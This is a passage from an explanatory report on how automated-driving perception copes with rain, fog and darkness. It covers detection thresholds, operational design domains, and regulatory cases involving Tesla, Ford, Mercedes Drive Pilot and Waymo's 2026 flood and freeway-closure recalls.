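Simulated rain has similar problems. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) simulates wet surfaces as well as falling drops. A detector trained on the clear-weather dataset Cityscapes scored 19.9 on the heaviest synthetic rain and 19.1 on real rain from ACDC. The similar scores make the synthetic images a plausible test set, although the two sets could still cause different mistakes. In a related experiment on labelling every pixel of a scene, results on real rain improved for some classes of object and got worse for others.

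### Restoring the image before detection

Instead of retraining the detector, developers can put a second network in front of it to remove haze or brighten dark images. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested several such networks on everyday photographs and real outdoor scenes. On synthetic haze, one network raised a detector's score from 50.5 to 77.9. On real haze, it raised the same detector's score only from 42.6 to 45.5. In real low light, two brightening networks lowered the detector's score from 49.2 to 46.3 and 47.6.

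Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to a difference in sensitivity. A restoration network's output changes gradually with its input, whereas a detector can switch abruptly between finding an object and missing it, or between one label and another. They measured the detector to be nearly ten times more sensitive than the restoration network to small changes in haze, so it can react strongly to faint restoration artefacts that a person would not notice.

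Their alternative is to train the detector to restore images as a side task, using the same early layers for both jobs. This raised the real-haze score to 49.2 and the low-light score to 53.8, so learning to restore images seems to help the detector more than giving it restored images. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) reports that a 2024 comparison by Gupta and colleagues also found that restored images did not necessarily give the best detection. The literature summary in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) concludes that training on bad-weather data generally works better than restoring images first.

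### Fusion that tolerates a blinded camera

The simplest way to prepare a fusion network for sensor failure is to blank out one sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work without it. This method treats the camera as either working or useless, but snow on a lens often covers only part of the view.

*RAF* handles partial blockage of the camera by estimating its reliability separately for each region of the image. During training, the network compares the camera image with lidar and radar measurements of the same spot. It learns to recognise agreement between them from images labelled fully clear or fully blocked. In use, it estimates reliability from the camera image alone and keeps 20% to 100% of the camera's signal in each region.

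The researchers tested this with two existing lidar-radar networks on K-Radar, a dataset of drives in varied weather. They scored the networks by average precision in locating cars on a map of the surroundings.

| Network | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with *RAF* | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
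| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF with *RAF* | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Without *RAF*, adding a camera lowered 3D-LRF's score by as much as 8 points when the view was blocked. With *RAF*, both networks kept the camera's benefit in clear views and lost almost nothing when the camera was useless. The explicit training on reliability was essential. When L4DR learned the weights only from its detection errors, its overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below that of the version with no weighting.

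These are good results, but they cover only cars, not pedestrians, and the method does not detect whether the lidar or radar is failing. L4DR with *RAF* also processed only about four frames a second on a desktop graphics card, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 3 metres between frames at that rate. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), many tests of lidar-radar fusion use the same types of weather for training and testing, so they provide little evidence of how well a network works in other weather.

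### Choosing the detection threshold

Developers can also change a car's behavior without retraining its software, by adjusting the confidence threshold below which the software ignores a detection. Raising the threshold reduces false braking but makes the car miss more real obstacles. The table below uses invented numbers for a drive with 100 real obstacles. Its last three columns show the total harm, measured in false brakings, if one missed obstacle is as bad as 1, 10 or 100 false brakings.

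| Threshold | Missed obstacles | False brakings | Harm if a miss counts as 1 | Harm if a miss counts as 10 | Harm if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 60 | 62 | 80 | 260 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 65 | 515 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 124 | 1,204 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 301 | 3,001 |

The best threshold is 0.6 if a miss is no worse than a false braking, 0.4 if a miss is 10 times as bad, and 0.2 if it is 100 times as bad. Better software could reduce both misses and false brakings, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

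Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, give a rule for deciding whether to keep an individual detection. Let p be the probability that the detection is a real object, and let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping the detection adds an average of 1 − p false alarms. Dropping it adds an average of p misses, which are as bad as λp false alarms. The software should therefore keep the detection whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is about 9% when λ is 10.

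The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which weather can distort. In real fog, about 17% of the detections near that 9% limit were correct, so the software was underestimating their probabilities and would have discarded some that it should have kept.

Taylor and colleagues also measured how many false detections result from a fixed limit on misses, using a detector they did not retrain. With a threshold calibrated on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the night figure back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Most of these would not make a car brake, because they lie outside its path or vanish before the tracker confirms them, but no planner could sensibly react to that many. Even with the threshold close to zero, the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects, which only a better network or sensor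 can find.

### Tesla's unexpected braking

The US investigation PE22002, into "phantom braking" in Tesla cars, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a software fix. The cars slowed sharply on apparently empty roads while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. Their separate emergency-braking system was not involved.

NHTSA (2022) opened the investigation on 16 February 2022, citing 354 complaints over the previous nine months and an estimated 416,000 cars. When the agency closed it on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's closing summary (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents from Tesla's own records, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. It gives 314 complaints for the opening date, not 354, and NHTSA does not explain the difference there.

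Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The absence of crashes is plausible because when a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a car behind that does not react gets only about 7 metres closer in that time. A driver following one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres, though a tailgater may have less than 7 metres.

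Tesla released firmware updates in February and March 2022 aimed at the programming behind the unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on 2 July that NHTSA had closed its 2022 investigation without requiring any action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". NHTSA added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

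NHTSA says only this much about the cause: some of Tesla's data "aligned with" the company's switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. A link is plausible because software can misclassify a shadow in a camera image as an obstacle, and radar does not detect shadows. But the timing is weak evidence of a link, because the investigation covered only cars from 2021 and 2022, and complaints about those cars could hardly have begun much before the switch, whatever the cause.

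Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) says that, in NHTSA's view, the updates appeared to have had the intended effect. The closing summary mentions the updates and then the falling numbers, but does not say that the updates caused the fall.

The updates may well have worked, but the fall in complaints is not enough to show it. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. The first update came out the month the investigation opened, when public attention was high, so complaints would probably have fallen later even if the cars had braked just as often. Owners may also have got used to the problem, or stopped using the features on roads where it happened. The counts don't account for distance driven with the features on. Tesla also kept changing its software for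 four more years, so a real improvement could have come from a later release.

Complaints also continued for some time after the updates. If the yearly figures count complaints to the agency, about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023. Some may describe earlier events, and publicity may have prompted others, but the complaints do not show that the updates quickly fixed the problem. A better test would use Tesla's driving logs to compare unrequested brakings per thousand miles in cars with and without the update over the same weeks.

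None of these figures cover missed obstacles. Tesla could have reduced phantom braking by making the software better at recognising shadows, or by raising a threshold so that it ignored more of everything, including some real obstacles. Either change would reduce complaints, because drivers notice at once when the car brakes for nothing, but may never learn that the software missed a stopped vehicle if they braked for it themselves. To find out which change Tesla made, an investigator would have to run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes with real obstacles and count how many each version missed.

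## Limiting where and when the function may run

Some conditions stay dangerous even after developers have improved the sensors and software. Developers can keep the function out of those conditions by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD) and making the car enforce the limits. A motorway function doesn't have to detect a child running out between parked cars, provided the car prevents it from running on other roads.

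### Writing down an ODD

A car cannot obey the limit "no heavy rain" until somebody decides how many millimetres per hour count as heavy and how the car will measure them. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503, gives developers a common way to write such limits down. It sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy, in which broad headings divide into narrower ones, and for the format of the definition. The taxonomy covers both static and dynamic attributes. The entries for an invented motorway function might look like this:

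| Attribute | Limit | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with a central barrier | Map and position |
| Speed | Up to 95 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors |
| Light | Daylight | Clock and position, or camera brightness |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor or weather feed |
| Temperature | Above 4 °C | Outside thermometer |
| Roadworks | None | Map updates and cameras |
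| Connectivity | Map updated within the last hour | Data connection |

Developers have to work out the last column themselves, because the ISO standard does not cover how a car should monitor the attributes. They can therefore follow the standard and still write a limit that the car cannot check. Such a limit appears only in the owner's manual, and the driver has to enforce it.

### Fixed limits and changing ones

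To check fixed limits, the car works out its position, matches it to a stretch of road on a map, and looks up whether the developers have approved that stretch. If they have not, the driver cannot switch the function on.

The matching can go wrong because ordinary satellite positioning may be off by several metres. That is enough to place a car on a motorway when it is on a parallel road, as in the case that Abbaspour and colleagues constructed. Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system, Drive Pilot, therefore compares satellite positions with a detailed map and with the landmarks, signs and road geometry that the car's sensors detect (Mercedes-Benz, 2021).

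Maps also go out of date. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a Ford drove through roadworks in Philadelphia in 2024 with a map that gave the speed limit as 55 mph, although signs showed a reduced limit of 45 mph. Mercedes sends its cars updates about roadworks and accidents over a data connection. The updates help only while the connection works, so the ODD should cover connectivity too.

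A car needs a sensor or a weather feed to detect rain, fog and darkness, which it can encounter in the middle of a trip. If its map shows that the approved road ends in 2 kilometres, a car travelling at 95 km/h has 76 seconds' notice. A rain sensor gives no notice, because it reacts only when drops hit the glass. A weather feed gives earlier warning but is less precise. If it updates every five minutes, the car travels about 8 kilometres between updates.

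Developers can compensate by setting a stricter limit than perception requires. If perception works reliably in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, they might end automated driving at 5 mm per hour, so that the car has time to hand over before the rain gets worse. This makes the function available less often, since it also switches off in showers it could have handled. Drive Pilot has a wetness sensor in the wheel well to detect water thrown up from the road. TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) also lists an outside temperature above 4 °C among the conditions for switching Drive Pilot on. This is presumably a margin against ice, which a thermometer cannot detect directly.

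*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) describes a wider change in research. Engineers used to treat the ODD as a fixed description of where a system may operate, but they increasingly use it as an input to software that monitors conditions during the drive and reduces the function as they near a limit.

### How much risk an exclusion removes

The total risk of a function is the sum, over all the conditions it drives in, of each condition's share of the distance multiplied by its risk per kilometre:

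R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

If dense fog accounts for 2% of the distance driven and 30% of the risk, a kilometre in fog is 15 times as risky as the average kilometre and 21 times as risky as a kilometre in other conditions. Fog is an obvious candidate for exclusion, because giving up 2% of the distance could remove up to 30% of the risk.

The actual gain is usually smaller, because the car may not recognise the fog or somebody may still make the journey. Let q be the share of the fog risk that occurs in fog the car recognises in time. Let k be the risk of whoever drives instead, divided by the function's risk in the same fog. The exclusion then changes total risk by −30% × q × (1 − k).

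| Share of fog risk recognised | Nobody drives (k = 0) | Replacement half as risky (k = 0.5) | Equally risky (k = 1) | Half as risky again (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −30% | −15% | 0 | +15% |
| 80% | −24% | −12% | 0 | +12% |
| 50% | −15% | −7.5% | 0 | +7.5% |

A robotaxi company can come close to the "nobody drives" column by suspending trips, if its passengers do not drive their own cars instead. Waymo restricted its service in 2026 because of flooded roads and roadworks. In a privately owned car, the driver usually continues through the fog, so the risk depends on how well that person drives in fog. If the driver is worse than the function, excluding fog increases the risk, and better recognition of fog increases it further.

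A car that recognises fog on 80% of the foggy distance may recognise much less than 80% of the fog risk, because it may miss the stretches where its cameras perform worst. If the missed 20% of the distance carries half the fog risk, the reduction with a driver half as risky as the function is 7.5%, not 12%. False alarms can also increase risk. If the car wrongly excludes 5% of the distance in good conditions, and the driver there is 1.5 times as risky as the function, total risk rises by 1.75%.

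Developers also have to estimate the 30%, and dangerous conditions are often rare. If a fleet has had 20 crashes, 6 of them in fog, the 95% confidence interval for fog's share runs from about 12% to 54%. If the true share is near 12%, excluding fog may not be worth the extra handovers.

### Regulation 157 and Drive Pilot

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a lane. According to Future Transport News, it was the first binding international regulation on level 3 automation. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These conditions largely rule out head-on collisions and encounters with the road users who are hardest for perception software to detect, although a stranded motorist can still be standing in the lane.

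The regulation at first limited the speed to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since 4 January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). With the half-second delay and braking rate used earlier, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 127 metres from 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to detect a stationary obstacle from about four times as far away.

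Such systems also need permission under each country's traffic law. S&P Global (2026) reports that only a few countries have granted it, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

Drive Pilot's first approval, in December 2021, covered 13,191 kilometres of German motorway, nearly the whole network, so the limits that mattered to owners were conditions that change during a drive. At first the system worked only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. The version approved in December 2024 runs at up to 95 km/h in flowing traffic, but according to TÜV Rheinland its conditions include being in the right-hand lane and having a vehicle ahead. A driver can therefore lose the function when the lorry in front takes an exit. Roadworks or missing lane markings also trigger a request for the driver to take over.

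California's limits were tighter. In June 2023, the California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, issued a permit that restricted Drive Pilot to daylight, speeds up to 40 mph and highways in named regions. The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. It also excluded any other weather found to impair the system's performance, a limit that depends on how well the car can judge its own perception.

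Customers found little use for such a narrow function. S&P Global says such systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and that regular deactivation disappointed buyers. BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the updated 7 Series in 2026, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. InsideEVs reports that the updated Mercedes S-Class comes without Drive Pilot. Mercedes is instead introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, a level 2 system. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes cited both the system's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying level 3 state by state in the US. Mercedes plans to offer supervised driving in German cities from the end of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mercedes-Benz to roll out MB. DRIVE ASSIST PRO urban driving system*.

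These makers are thus replacing a function that could not be used in most conditions with functions that can be used in many more but require the driver to catch errors. Whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on how well drivers supervise.

### New UN rules, and China

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185. Regulation 157 specifies the permitted roads, whereas Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. This allows many more kinds of operational design domain (ODD), but the result depends on how critically the authorities examine each manufacturer's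 argument. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

After the regulation is adopted, a country that is party to the underlying agreement can still object to it or decline to apply it, under the procedure in a United Nations notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

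S&P Global reported in April 2026 that China also prohibits hands-free driving with both advanced level 2 and level 3 systems. The ban may keep drivers more ready to act, but it does not keep the function off unsuitable roads.

### Mapped roads for hands-free driving

Two of the best-known American level 2 systems use a map to decide where drivers may take their hands off the wheel. One of them, General Motors' Super Cruise, works hands-free only on roads that the company has mapped. GM began with divided motorways and has since added some undivided highways. How strictly a map limits the function therefore depends on which roads the company includes.

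Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving in "Blue Zones", which are mapped motorways that meet Ford's criteria for lane width and curvature. In the 2022 cars the NTSB examined, the hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph. Above that speed, or outside a Blue Zone, drivers could still use a hands-on mode at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings.

The table compares the limits. The stopping distances use the same half-second delay and braking as before.

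| Function | Level | Where it may run | Top speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, California, 2023 | 3 | Approved highways in daylight | 40 mph | 36 m |
| Drive Pilot, Germany, 2024 | 3 | Motorways, right-hand lane, behind another vehicle | 95 km/h (59 mph) | 71 m |
| Regulation 157, current maximum | 3 | Roads with a barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists | 130 km/h (81 mph) | 127 m |
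| BlueCruise hands-free, 2022 car | 2 | Blue Zones | 80 mph | 124 m |
| BlueCruise hands-on, 2022 car | 2 | Most roads with lane markings | 113 mph | 238 m |

The least restricted function in the table is thus one that depends on a human to notice what it misses.

Even inside a Blue Zone, BlueCruise could run above 65 mph, where its cruise control did not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had earlier detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this design to avoid false braking for signs and bridges, which is more likely at long range. The owner's manual did not mention the restriction. Automatic emergency braking remained available, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. The driver was therefore the only dependable protection against a stopped car between 65 and 80 mph.

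### The dispute over locking driver assistance to its ODD

Tesla described Autopilot as designed for highways with a central divider, no cross traffic and clear lane markings, and not for city streets or bad weather with poor visibility. But the system didn't use maps to restrict where it could run, so drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the car detected lane markings. In 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. After investigating the crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had done so.

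The other five manufacturers described steps they were taking. Tesla did not formally respond, but told investigators that ODD limits do not apply to level 2 because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). Tesla believes an attentive driver can also use Autopilot safely on undivided roads. NHTSA had no plans for a verification method and said it would use its powers over defects if a problem emerged.

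In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing lorry, in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was travelling at 68 mph on a road with more than 34 side roads and driveways within about 5 miles. Neither the car nor the driver reacted.

The NTSB set out its fullest case for a lock in its 2020 report on another Tesla crash, in Mountain View, California. Level 2 cars can already determine what kind of road they are on, so a lock is technically feasible. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, so some will foreseeably use it on the wrong roads and stop paying attention. The NTSB argued that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to be attentive at all times and to choose suitable roads. ISO 21448's measures against foreseeable misuse partly support this reasoning.

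Tesla's position is stronger than the crashes make it look, because a lock removes the assistance but leaves the same person driving on the same road. If drivers stay attentive, a second check on lane position and distance could make undivided roads safer, and a lock would do harm. UN rules for level 2 systems, published on EUR-Lex, also leave responsibility with the driver. They restrict each system to defined boundaries but allow for environmental conditions it may not recognise.

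The disagreement is therefore about how drivers behave, and the evidence mostly favours the NTSB. Before the Williston crash, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB's 2026 report cites a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) in which drivers using a hands-on level 2 system received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers can watch the road with their hands off the wheel, so these warnings are only an indirect measure of attention. The report also cites a survey by IIHS researchers in which between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their level 2 system as fully self-driving.

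Locking a function to approved roads has limits too, as two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 show. Both Fords were in hands-free mode on approved motorways at night, and neither braked before the crash. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary Honda, killing its driver. The Ford's driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In Philadelphia, a driver impaired by alcohol hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing both their drivers.

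The NTSB still praised the Blue Zone lock because it does not rely on drivers to obey the limits on where hands-free mode may be used. But it criticized Ford for keeping the mode available in roadworks with reduced speed limits, and for letting drivers use the optional speed-limit assistance to set a cruising speed up to 20 mph over the limit. In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what the whole system can do, and asked Ford to tighten its speed tolerances. According to CBT News, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired.

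A speed cap would be easy to enforce because a car measures its own speed far more reliably than it measures fog. Capping BlueCruise at 65 mph would shorten the stopping distance from 124 to 85 metres and keep the cruise control within the range where it can respond to stopped vehicles. But on a road with a 70 mph limit, some drivers would switch the system off to keep up with traffic, so the benefit would depend on how safely they drive without it.

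Individual crashes cannot show how much a lock helps. The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 and then the two Ford crashes. A lock based on road type would have kept the function off in two of the six, Williston and Delray Beach, though the drivers might have crashed anyway. Driver inattention was a factor in all six, but this was almost inevitable, because when an attentive driver catches an error, there is usually no crash to investigate.

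A proper test would compare crashes per mile when the function is on, inside and outside its ODD, to those of unassisted drivers on the same roads. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems on. In 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation and classified NHTSA's action as unacceptable. The NTSB's new recommendations to NHTSA cover crash notification, data recording and driver monitoring, but not mileage.

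## Waymo's limits for flooded roads and roadworks in 2026

Ford and Tesla sell their cars, so they depend on owners to respect any limit that the software does not enforce. Waymo owns its driverless robotaxis and can change within hours where they operate. In 2026 it restricted where they could go as a stopgap while its engineers worked on how the software handled flooded roads and freeway (motorway) roadworks. In both cases, its cars got into the same kind of trouble again.

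### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. More than 4 inches of rain fell at the city's airport that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Waymo reported in a defect filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept the car into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026).

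Waymo defined the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for a lane that might be too flooded to cross. The fault was in the car's response, and a better camera would not have helped because the car had already detected the water. Depth is harder to detect because cameras and lidar mostly register the surface of muddy water, so software has to infer it from clues such as how much of the kerb still shows. A car that stopped for every sheet of water would stop constantly in ordinary rain, and a stationary car on a fast road is also a hazard. This may be why Waymo's engineers let the car continue slowly, though the filing gives no reason.

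Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 driving systems on vehicles capable of driverless operation. No car had to visit a workshop, and Waymo had no owners to notify. In a statement printed by Traffic Technology Today, the company called the problem "an area of improvement" and said it was working on additional software safeguards.

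Those safeguards were to be the final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report. No such report seems to be public as of early December, more than seven months after the flood. Some coverage, including Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), refers to a software update that addressed the issue, but the change Waymo reported applying to every car in April limited where and when the cars could drive.

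### Floods that outran the limits

The April limits failed within a month. Another empty car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May (date from Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). It stood there for roughly an hour before Waymo recovered it, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo had a rule for such storms, but it was not triggered in time. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that the road flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect.

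Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main. No weather feed would show such flooding, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop by itself.

A passenger named Knudsen described a worse failure to the same newspaper. Her Waymo tried to pull over for safety, got stuck in a flooded church car park, and needed a remote agent to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, whereas the San Antonio car had slowed down. It then jerked and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes. If Knudsen's account is accurate, her car either failed to detect the water or badly misjudged its depth, so the flood problem probably involved perception as well as response.

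Waymo then suspended service in several cities as more storms approached. Transport Topics reported five cities, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported six. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

Flooding also stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco on 18 November. Downtown received 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and almost nine-tenths of the November average, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor still counted at least five stuck in flooded streets. Waymo paused the service shortly after 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day. Remote operators took half an hour to move one passenger's car into the right-hand lane.

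Engadget's reporter could not tell whether the cars were unable to drive through the water or had stopped to avoid it. If they had stopped to avoid deep water, the response that failed in San Antonio had improved, but the cars still stopped where they blocked traffic. If they had driven in and got stuck, little had changed since April. In either case, halving the number of cars on the road would roughly halve the number that get stuck, but would not reduce the risk for each remaining car.

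Waymo can avoid this by pausing service before the rain arrives. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company suspended service in the city in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. On 22 November 2026, Waymo acted further ahead of the weather, announcing that service would stop at 4 a.m. the next day. It cited storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company described knowing when to stay off the roads as part of operating responsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

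### Twenty-four drives into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly drove into closed freeway sections. Waymo listed the spring incidents in a second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from a later filing, summarised in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

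| Dates in 2026 | Cars | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had new procedures for closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
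| 9 November | 3 | Drove into a work zone marked with cones | Added further limits on 10 and 11 November |

The causes were more mixed than in San Antonio. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

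The resulting recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 systems. The new software was better at recognising freeway work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides restarted on 29 July in Phoenix, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

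Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Citing video of the encounter, Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo.

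On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It announced the decision six days later, saying the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

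The DMV's incident with three cars took place on 5 November, while the three cars in the last row of the table entered a work zone on 9 November. If both dates are right, these were separate events, and the second happened three days after Waymo had narrowed its limits specifically to prevent such incidents.

Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes on 19 November. It covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on the remedy when The Straits Times reported the filing in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

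The other recall filed that day concerned hand signals. In May, a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and once they had cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong attributes this to software that did not retain the instruction while the officer was out of sight. As in San Antonio, the car perceived the situation correctly but then acted wrongly. Waymo completed a software fix on 6 November.

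### Fast limits, late triggers

A company that owns its fleet can apply limits very quickly. Waymo imposed its flood limits on the day of the San Antonio incident and restricted freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area incursions. The software took much longer, reaching the first cars 29 days after those incursions and the last cars after 42 days. Over those weeks, only the restriction fully prevented driverless Waymos from entering closed freeway lanes, because it kept them off freeways.

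A limit takes effect only after someone decides it is needed. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. Stopping after the first incident would have prevented those five. In the autumn, eight cars entered closed lanes over five weeks before Waymo narrowed its limits.

Forecasts and maps leave further gaps. A flood alert covers a large area, but the depth of water in a given street depends on its slope and whether the drains are blocked. Even a recently updated map will not show cones that a crew moved an hour ago, or a police traffic break. In Phoenix, all six cars drove into closures even though the authorities had scheduled them in advance.

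Emergency officials could fill some of these gaps. New California rules authorise them to order a company's driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This would help with a flooded underpass once an officer has seen it, but would do less for the first car to arrive. A car travelling at 30 mph also covers a mile in two minutes.

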